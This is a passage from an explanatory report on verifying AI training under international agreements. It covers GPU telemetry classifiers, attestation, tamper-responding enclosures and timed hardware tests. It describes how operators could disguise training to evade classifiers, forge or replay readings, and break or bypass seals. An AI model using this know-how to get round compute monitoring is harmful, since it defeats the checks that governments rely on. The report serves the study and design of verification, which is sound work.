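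Chips that train copies of one model on different data have to combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, 16-bit gradients come to 14 gigabytes per training step. Sending text to 10,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, with four bytes per token, takes two megabytes per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting a group of chips to an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. Traffic inside the group is a weaker sign of training, because chips that share a large model also exchange a lot of data during inference.

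Finally, training draws high power more steadily than inference does. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply free for additional servers, compared with about 21% for inference. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but at different times, whereas training servers peaked together.

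### An experiment with nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals once per second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, two measures of utilisation, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

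The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, including averages, spreads and measures of how strongly a signal repeats. They then classified the windows using a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. The forest combines the trees' answers into a probability that the chip is training.

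The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (false-positive rate). The researchers tested it on runs excluded from fitting, but the fitting data could still include other runs of the same program. When they held out whole programs, using only undisguised ones, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

The classifier fitted on traces from eight GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever model was left out. The other eight had probably run many of the same programs, so this is better evidence that the classifier works on new chips than that it works on new software. Variety in the data also mattered, since a classifier fitted on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

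The researchers also devised 20 families of disguises over five rounds and refitted the classifier after each round. Excluding the last round, it averaged 95.2% on families it had not been fitted to. In the last round, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked, and the refitted classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguises it had no examples of. With examples, it caught all of them, but a real verifier may never get an example of a disguise that works.

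Detection was at least 99.6% when the disguised training used several GPUs, which is encouraging because large runs need thousands. Rahman and Tajdari credit this partly to traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. But their nine signals don't include NVLink traffic, so the classifier could have picked up only its indirect effects. Their readings were also too infrequent to follow a one-second rhythm directly, so the classifier probably relied more on slower changes. In simulations of a data-centre power meter, Kimpson and colleagues detected nearly all training with two readings per second but only a third with one.

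The experiment used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and its inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which is a large part of what data-centre chips do. The false-positive rate on real services could therefore be quite different from 3.06%. The result also holds only if nobody forges the readings, a problem the next section covers.

### What other classifiers measured

Other studies report similar accuracy, but several of them answered a different question.

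Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of neural network, using data from MIT's Supercloud cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, which produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings because many jobs used several chips. The labels give the type of network. An accuracy of 95% is a strong result for picking the right type out of ten, but it doesn't show that the same classifiers could separate training a network from running it.

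WAVE, a 2026 system, uses 24 performance counters to identify families of inference workloads. Rahman and Tajdari put its accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. An inspector might accept that slowdown for a short test, but no data centre could run WAVE continuously. Its accuracy is not comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own, because WAVE distinguishes one kind of inference from another.

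According to Ansari, RAND's 2025 game-theoretic study proposes a simpler way to recognise AI workloads, by the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-adds. Like heavy use of the matrix units, this share can help separate AI from other work, but not training from inference.

A related measure, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic, has the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt was among the closest matches. Because of this overlap, their classifier uses changes over time as well as averages.

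*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted a model only to power readings from training Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, were similar, while those from inference were different. But readings from training an image-recognition network were also different, and those from training BERT, an older kind of language model, were near the boundary between similar and different. The method seems to detect only one kind of training, so a verifier would need examples of every other kind it wanted to catch.

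### Measuring from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that took ten million samples per second instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been fitted on. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a much slower and cheaper instrument should work almost as well.

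The researchers tested four disguises. For each one, they trained the classifier on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a test for the dip in current during the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69% on the models for which the researchers reported the slowdown.

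Their inference runs processed prompts but never generated answers. The classifiers also did not transfer well when Kimpson applied two of them to recordings from another experiment, which used a much smaller model on the same type of GPU. One labelled every window of prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one run in which training was hidden alongside inference.

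Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records its current during those activities, and a model then flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach in 2024, when they thought that classifying chips from power readings would probably be difficult if the adversary were a state. In the experiment, the chip was permitted to process prompts, write answers and sit idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds.

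This monitor's alarm indicates undeclared work, which includes more than training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip did non-AI work that the operator had not declared. That suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but the recordings then have to cover every permitted workload and contain no training. In one test with an incomplete set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working. Kimpson recommends checking such a monitor regularly by running known training on the chip.

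The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, more than eight hours of which were idle. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

### Why most alarms could be false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has the same problem. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs and 1% of them are secretly training a model while the rest do other work. In one 30-second window, the classifier flags 98.9% of the 1,000 training GPUs, or 989. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,000, or 3,029. About three in four of the 4,018 alarms are therefore false.

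| Share of chips secretly training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 22% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 97% |

In the experiment, by contrast, more than 97% of alarms were correct. The classifier had the same error rates, but most of the runs were training, so fewer runs could trigger a false alarm. If the training chips in the example used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, there would be 430 true alarms, and the share of alarms that were false would rise to 88%.

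A verifier can require a higher probability before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.11%.

### When repeated readings help

A training run lasts for days or months, so a verifier can wait for more evidence. This works very well if the classifier's errors are random. Suppose the verifier divides the day into three-minute blocks and acts only when all six windows in a block look like training. The chance of a false alarm in a given block is then 0.0306⁶, or less than one in a billion. Together, the 99,000 honest chips would produce about one false alarm a month, while a chip that was training would trigger an alarm in 94% of blocks.

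But errors often come from the job itself. If an inference service looks like training at noon, it will probably still look like training at one o'clock. In the extreme case, the 3.06% would consist entirely of jobs that the classifier always gets wrong, and the same 3,029 chips would raise alarms all month. In Kimpson's test, one of the earlier classifiers made this kind of error, getting every window of prompt processing wrong.

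Combining readings from many chips has the same limitation. If 1,000 linked chips are all training, about 989 of them will trigger alarms at once, compared with about 31 if none are training and false alarms are random. An inspector could easily tell these two cases apart. But if the chips are all running one service that resembles training, nearly all of them may trigger alarms together.

Kimpson and colleagues tested a way of combining readings on simulated data from a whole data centre. For each five-minute window, they found p, the share of known honest windows that looked at least as much like training as that window did. They then calculated 1/(2√p) and multiplied together the results from successive windows. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the running total by about 0.7, while a suspicious one with p = 0.0025 multiplies it by 10. The alarm goes off when the total passes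 1,000. For honest windows the factor averages 1, so if those windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in a single window, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the strongest disguise the researchers found, it detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For most of the remaining runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. In a small experiment, training with that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result.

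This method detects regular schedules, which some legitimate workloads also have. For example, a model may process a large batch of documents in equal steps, with a pause after each. Repetition would then strengthen the false alarm. The verifier would need to investigate the job once, confirm what it was, and add its pattern to a list of known exceptions.

### Does training always use three times the energy?

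Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training cannot reduce its energy use below a certain minimum. They conclude that training must use three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because it includes a backward pass.

Training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, but the chips' power draw need not differ. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights runs on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and draw 700 watts. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so each chip can train on about 667 tokens per second, using 1.05 joules per token. Processing a prompt takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, so each chip can process 2,000 prompt tokens per second, using 0.35 joules per token. A power meter shows 700 watts per chip in both cases.

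The argument therefore constrains an evader only if the verifier also knows how many tokens the chip processed, and none of the nine signals provides that number. The part of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier that separates training from inference relies on patterns over time. It doesn't use absolute power levels, which they removed to keep it from learning the characteristics of particular chips.

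The argument becomes useful with a trustworthy token count. If the chip drew 700 watts all day but processed only 1,000 prompt tokens per second, half its capacity would be unexplained, which is enough to train on 333 tokens per second. An operator hiding this training would have to claim about 1,000 prompt tokens per second that no customer had sent. Billing records or network traffic might expose the lie, but counting the text that leaves the building would not be enough, because models also process long prompts and often generate reasoning that users never receive.

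Even then, the factor of three applies only when inference uses the chip efficiently. A chip generating an answer for a single user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In the earlier example, it needed 15 milliseconds per token for a model of the same size. At half of 700 watts, that is more than 5 joules per token, or five times the energy used in training. Serving many users together reduces the energy per token, so the verifier would need to know how many requests the chip handled at once. The operator can also change the energy per operation, as Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, which adds to the uncertainty.

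### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

Reinforcement learning combines writing answers, which is inference, with adjusting the weights, which is training. Both are part of developing one model.

Generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP (25%) if the developer trains once on every token the model generates, and 8 of every 14 (57%) if the developer discards three of every four answers. Its share of the time can be larger than its share of the arithmetic, because generation is often limited by memory.

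The best way to combine readings depends on the kind of training the verifier expects. Suppose the same chips generate answers for eight minutes and then update the weights for two. A perfect classifier would label four out of five windows as inference. A monitor that labeled the whole workload by majority vote would miss the training, but one that checked for a few consecutive training windows would detect it.

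In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and is then trained on them. If the developer uses separate chips for the two jobs, a monitor that labels the answer-writing chips as inference is correct, but the verifier would have to learn where the answers go to find out that these chips are helping to train a model. One possible sign is that the chips need new copies of the weights as training proceeds. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits, each copy is 200 gigabytes, and an ordinary service has little reason to load a new one every few minutes. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson list no reinforcement learning among their runs, so it is unclear how well their classifiers would work whether the two jobs run on separate chips or the same ones.

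The EU's rule on synthetic data shows that the law doesn't follow the division between training and inference either. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial training of large models but say that future agreements may need to cover inference or later stages of training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further, predicting that it would not be enough to verify only how much compute goes to training and how much to inference. If a chip generates text all day, the verifier would also need to know whether the text went to customers or into another model's training data.

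## Why should an outside party believe what a chip reports?

The classifiers in the previous section worked on readings that nobody had altered. But a reading passes through the chip's firmware, the driver, Nvidia's management library, a monitoring program and a network before a regulator sees it, and a company that owns its chips controls nearly all of these. The company could change the library to report 300 watts for a GPU drawing 700, or send readings it saved last week from an inference server, and the numbers would look normal in both cases.

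A partial solution is for the chip to sign statements about itself that the owner's software can't forge, which data-centre GPUs can already do in a limited way. But the signatures are trustworthy only if the signing key stays secret, and the owner, who has the chip in its own building, could try to extract the key. The more ambitious proposals therefore add physical protection.

### How a chip signs a statement about itself

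A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

According to Ansari, the chain of trust on Nvidia's H100 starts with keys fused into the chip at manufacture. A message with a valid signature must have come from a particular genuine chip, unless someone has copied its private key. The verifier also has to trust the list that matches public keys to chips, because a false entry could make a simulated chip look real. The manufacturer normally keeps this list. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

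When the chip powers on, a process called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. The owner can replace the driver but can't load firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed. Signed firmware may still have flaws, and the signature on a faulty version stays valid after someone discovers the fault. Chips with rollback protection can block that version by storing a minimum version number in secure memory and refusing anything older.

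The chip also computes a hash of its firmware and settings, a short fingerprint that would change if they did. A verifier can then ask for an attestation report:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip combines this number with its identity and the hash, and signs the result.
3. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hash with the value for approved firmware, and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent.

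Without the random number, an owner could save a good report on Monday, change the chip's configuration, and send Monday's report again on Tuesday. But even a fresh report covers only the chip that signed it. A company with 1,000 registered chips and 200 secret ones could supply 1,000 accurate reports without revealing the other 200.

### Approved firmware can run any model

Attestation shows that a chip is running approved firmware, but not what the computation is for. An H100 could train a model at noon and serve users at one o'clock with the same firmware and settings, and its two reports would differ only in the random number and the signature.

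Confidential computing, the mode that turns off a GPU's performance counters, extends the protection to a customer's own program. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the machine that neither the operating system nor the hardware's owner should be able to read or change. On Hopper and Blackwell servers, the trusted execution environment on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation report before exchanging encrypted data with the GPU. Cloud customers use this to hide their work from the machine's owner, whereas a regulator would use it to find out what the owner had run.

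The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on records for this purpose, according to Petrie and Aarne. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures and work out how the developer trained the model. A developer that didn't want to share its code could instead run an automatic checker inside the protected environment and release only the result. Either way, the records can support a claim about one job but can't rule out others, because the developer could run those without the recording software.

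Nvidia has been extending confidential computing to larger groups of chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early version that covered a single server and was not claimed to resist sophisticated physical tampering. A year later, Ansari still named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, but based this on a 2024 report. By then Nvidia had announced that confidential computing on Rubin would cover a rack of 72 GPUs and the links between them. Ten thousand chips would fill about 140 such racks, so verifying a frontier training run would also require protected connections between racks.

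### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari set out three protections that their monitoring method needs when the chip's owner might cheat.

The monitoring program must read the chip's counters through a route the owner can't tamper with, such as firmware that secure boot has checked. If it reads them through the ordinary driver, the owner can substitute any values.

The chip must sign its readings with a key held in the hardware before sending them to the verifier. Otherwise someone could replace a training chip's readings with those of a chip doing permitted work. The signed readings must also include a fresh number from the verifier, as an attestation report does, so that no one can pass off old readings as current.

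**Verified monitoring software.** Secure boot and attestation must cover the monitoring program and the classifier inside it. Otherwise, the chip's owner could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari did not build these protections, and they present the hardware as the next problem to solve. They did check one signal, the reported power draw, against a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop GPU. An outside meter can expose false power readings, but it can't check a chip's clock speed or memory use.

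The closest commercial system is probably Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on a customer's servers and sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud. On Blackwell and Rubin, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and correctly configured. Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. But this attestation doesn't authenticate every reading from a GPU. Unless the chip also signs the telemetry, a customer could alter the readings on its own server before they reached Nvidia.

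### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A more ambitious approach moves monitoring off the GPU and out of its owner's software. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-responding enclosure with a small second processor, now usually called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it.

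The processor's position on the data path matters because someone could feed false readings to a device that only monitored the path from the side. This position also lets the processor detect which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, may seem to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication. Because the processor checks the GPU's inputs and outputs, it relies less on what the GPU reports about its work.

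The computation required depends on which path the processor guards. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100's NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes per second, so encrypting all of that traffic would take about 6.8 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's peak 8-bit rate.

| Path | Gigabytes per second | Encryption cost, share of an H100's 8-bit rate |
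|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these overheads. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the first versions in the network card that connects a GPU to other servers, because it is already on the data path and data centres can replace it without changing the GPU. However, traffic between GPUs on NVLink never reaches the network card. To monitor that work, the card would have to read the GPU's memory, whose contents a skilled owner might be able to falsify.

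A guarantee processor could also improve on a secure meter by attaching the FLOP count to the data instead of the chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If chip A added that to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000. The proposed log lists where each part of the work came from, so the processor can avoid counting the original 2,000 twice. A verifier could use the log to tell whether two training runs contributed to the same model, which a meter that counted only each chip's operations could not show.

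The guarantee processor's logic would be open source. It can be much simpler than a GPU, so its designers could publish it without revealing the GPU maker's trade secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving the same instructions to processors from three manufacturers and accepting any answer that two agree on. No single manufacturer could then falsify a result.

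The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing these measures. In one design, its walls contain a fine mesh of conducting wire, and sensors detect the change in electrical resistance that a cut would cause. The system would then erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off.

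Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off more than a kilowatt of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through or along the enclosure.

Choosing the size of the enclosure is also difficult. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but would complicate repairs. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have about an even chance of at least one failure that year. The operator would need spare chips inside the enclosure or a trusted way to open it.

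Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor. He also notes that concentrating enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, although one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of circuits spread across a chip.

### Comparing a program with its expected path

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to confirm that a GPU program ran as written by comparing its execution with a reference. It divided programs into short segments, recorded performance counters such as instructions executed and memory reads while each segment ran normally, and checked whether later runs matched. The software version ran on a V100 and a consumer GPU. In tests on four neural networks, it detected an average of 95% of the attacks that altered them and raised false alarms on 2%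 of normal runs.

That version depended on Nvidia's profiling tools, which were slow and could not record every combination of events. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed circuits to do the comparison on the chip. The circuits slowed programs by 4.6% on average (from 0.4% to 9.2%) and took up about 0.03% of the chip's area. These results come from a simulation of a 2010 GPU, so the slowdown and area could be different on a modern AI chip.

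*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) checks the path a program takes through its instructions. It first maps the permitted paths through each kernel, then records which paths the GPU follows. It also records which kernel the main processor launched and with what settings, to reveal whether someone substituted a different but legitimate kernel. The team, most of whom work at Nvidia, reproduced a known attack on a small Jetson board, and WarpGuard detected it.

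Recording each function made eight AI inference programs run 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording smaller blocks of instructions made them run 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the slowdown came from the tools used to insert the recording code. Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available circuits for tracing a program's path, and adding some might make the method much faster.

Both systems protect an honest owner from an intruder. ShadowScope relies on the performance counters, and WarpGuard relies on the operating system and drivers, so a dishonest owner could defeat either one by changing those parts. A guarantee processor might reduce that reliance. Even then, the verifier would need a reference for every permitted program, and AI software such as PyTorch sometimes generates new kernels while it runs. These methods therefore seem better suited to confirming that a company ran a fixed, declared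 inference program than to recognising arbitrary training.

### Does the enclosure have to be unbreakable?

Researchers with physical access have broken trusted-execution systems of the kind these schemes use. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably also defeat the best enclosures available today, although they don't know how much it would cost per chip.

Ansari replies that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals, cameras and inspections so that a state can't move much nuclear material without a serious risk of detection, even though moving it is still physically possible. An AI inspector could aim for the same standard, called tamper evidence.

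An outside party has fairly strong grounds to believe what chips report about large training runs, because hiding such a run would require tampering with many chips. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in a month takes about ten thousand chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed chips and secretly opens ten thousand. If an inspector checks 50 at random and can recognise a broken seal, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If the country opened only 100 chips, the chance would fall to about 5%, but those chips would need more than eight years to finish the same run.

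This calculation depends on the inspector recognising tampering. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people have defeated some Cold War seals, and they recommend combining seals with cameras, which most data centres already have. Repairs are another weak point, since a technician with permission to open an enclosure and replace a part might also tamper with the hardware.

Tamper evidence also deters only cheaters who care about being caught. If a government openly left an agreement and removed the monitoring hardware from its chips, the other countries would know at once, but the chips would still work. Preventing that would require an enclosure that disabled the chip before anyone could get around the controls, which is much harder to build than a tamper-evident one.

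### Why should the owner trust the chip?

The owner also has reasons for distrust, starting with what others could learn from the readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, training data or program code. That is true, but people can infer a good deal from physical measurements. They cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Almusaddar and colleagues cite another in which researchers used performance counters to learn about a model's layers during training. One reading per second reveals much less than those methods did, but months of readings from every chip would show a competitor roughly when a company started a large run, how many chips it used and how often the run stopped.

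Telemetry can also leak by accident. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in China Telecom's network through Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a program that shares GPU readings with other monitoring software. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that the program is meant for internal use but doesn't always require a password. Lava could not tell exactly where the chips were, but their presence alone was sensitive because export controls barred their sale to China.

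To limit disclosure, the proposed flexHEG device would check the data inside its enclosure and release only a signed result, for example that a run stayed below a FLOP limit. Under the rules in the 2024 report, the device would send information out only with the owner's permission and review, and it could work without an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues still list protecting trade secrets as a problem that needs further research.

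A chip owner may also fear that the monitoring functions hide a way to control the chip. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the agency's two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and, the agency said, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The agency asked Nvidia for supporting documents, but its statement included no evidence of a backdoor.

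Nvidia denied the allegation within a week of the summons in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs have none of these and never should. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., was repeating an earlier denial, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company argues that a kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

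Nvidia's post distinguishes built-in controls from optional software that customers install knowingly. By December 2025 the company had developed such software that could also estimate a chip's location, and TRT World reported that installing it would be optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to combat smuggling and diversion. The tool only reads data, so requiring it doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial of a kill switch. But these customers can no longer refuse the monitoring and remain in good standing with Nvidia.

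Attestation can't settle the dispute with China, because a valid report shows only that a chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved. If the Chinese government suspects Nvidia itself, Nvidia's signature won't reassure it. An American inspector would have the same problem with a chip designed and signed by a Chinese company.

This is the strongest reason for making the guarantee processor open source and giving several parties control over its updates. Petrie and colleagues propose that it accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties sign it, say five out of seven governments. To keep rules current, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Owners could worry that the group would impose ever stricter rules, so the proposal also allows a permanent right to return to a basic version, perhaps one that only limits the size of clusters. But if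 someone found a security flaw in that version, nobody could force owners to stop using it.

### How long would it take?

Security hardware built into new chips would take roughly four to eight years to develop and become widespread, according to estimates cited by Ansari and given by Petrie and Aarne. Petrie and Aarne warn that it would take longer if the industry's growth slowed, because older chips would remain a large share of the total.

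Adding hardware to existing machines could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and a fuller system in two to four if it were easy to fit to current servers. They estimate a budget of $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to at least 40 person-years, including 10 to 40 to design the guarantee processor. The harder requirement is cooperation from the chip makers and data-centre operators whose equipment would have to change.

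Prototypes so far cover only parts of the design. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from standard components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a later prototype that monitors power at high resolution. They had hoped to have hardware ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks very unlikely, since Ansari still classed the guarantee-processor design as "requires R&D" in April 2026.

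## Can a verifier test a chip it does not trust?

A verifier who trusts neither a chip's keys nor its firmware can still give the chip a task and time the answer. If only an H100 or something faster could finish within the time limit, a correct answer on time shows that such a chip had spare capacity. A late answer shows much less, because the chip may have been busy, the network may have been slow, or the operator may have waited before replying.

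Monfared and colleagues designed four such tests for the hardest case, in which the operator may have altered both the GPU and its host computer. They present the results as statistical signs of use, not as proof.

### How precise can timing be?

An earlier system, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), shows that under good conditions a verifier can detect a small change to a program by timing it. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from random numbers sent by the verifier, and keeps an A100 so busy that it has almost no time for anything else. A run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, so the verifier would have noticed. About one run in 200 of the unmodified program would also exceed the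 limit and have to be repeated.

The verifier in this experiment was a protected program on the same machine, and it knew the GPU's exact model and clock speed. Over the internet, ordinary variations in delay could easily hide a difference of two thousandths of a second. The verifier also had to compute the checksum itself, which took 22 seconds on one CPU and 102 on another. Someone monitoring thousands of chips needs tasks whose answers take much less computation to check than to produce.

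### Four tasks

A hash puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check. A hash function turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip tries inputs until one, combined with that number, gives a hash below a target. The verifier needs only one hash to check the chip's answer. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function that needs a megabyte of memory per thread, so the puzzle loads both the general-purpose cores and the memory.

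A single result is almost useless because solving time depends partly on luck. A chip working at a steady speed will take more than three times its average time on 5% of puzzles, so the verifier has to add up the times for many puzzles. By the paper's formulas, a chip running at full speed would exceed 1.39 times the total time expected at that speed for 20 puzzles in only 5% of cases, while a chip running at half speed would exceed the same limit about 93% of the time.

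Delay functions give steadier times. The chip squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and repeats this perhaps a million times. Starting from 3 with N = 35, the remainders are 9, 11, 16, 11, 16 and so on. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. Someone who knows the factors of N can compute the millionth remainder directly, but in practice N is too large to factor. The chip also sends a short proof that lets the verifier check the result without repeating the squarings. One chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the researchers ran hundreds at once, which keeps the general-purpose cores busy.

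Matrix puzzles target the tensor cores. The chip turns a random seed from the verifier into two matrices, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is not below the target value, the chip derives two new matrices and tries again. The researchers used square matrices with 32,768 rows, so each product takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, FLOP. An H100 needs at least 71 milliseconds to compute one product. If one product in 1,024 has a hash below the target value, the puzzle takes at least 73 seconds on average.

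*SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for blockchains based on useful computing, warns that downloading a matrix task may take longer than solving it. The verifier can avoid this delay by sending a seed from which the chip generates the input matrices, but the chip must still send back their product. At 32 bits per entry, a product of this size is 4.3 gigabytes, which takes more than three seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. The verifier could instead stop timing when it receives a hash of the product, and the chip could send the full matrix later.

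The fourth task tests memory. The verifier has the operator fill most of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip must return a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the answer will be late, because an H100's PCIe link is more than 20 times slower than its own memory.

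### Checking a product without repeating it

An operator could skip the multiplication in a matrix puzzle and invent a matrix with a winning hash, so the verifier has to check the product. Monfared and colleagues use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether AB = C, the verifier fills a column vector r with random 0s and 1s, then compares A(Br) with Cr.

The small multiplication from the first section gave a result C with rows (5, 11) and (14, 23). If r is (1, 1), then Br is (1, 3, 3), and both A(Br) and Cr are (16, 37). If the chip had returned 24 instead of 23, Cr would be (16, 38), and the verifier would detect the error. But with r = (1, 0), the check ignores the second column and misses the error.

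In exact arithmetic, a check with a random r misses a wrong product at most half the time. The probability that five independent checks all miss it is at most 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. Each check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each multiplication takes 2 × 32,768² FLOP. Five checks therefore take about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the FLOP needed to compute the product.

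The time saved is smaller than this suggests, because the check does very little arithmetic for each number it reads. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of 8-bit matrices with 16,384 rows. The inputs take up 256 megabytes, far more than the H100's 50-megabyte cache, so memory speed limits any check done after the multiplication. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the check on three kinds of chip and found that it takes less time relative to the full multiplication as the matrices grow. It takes relatively more time at 16 bits, where the matrix units speed up the full multiplication more than they speed up the check.

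### What rounding does to the check

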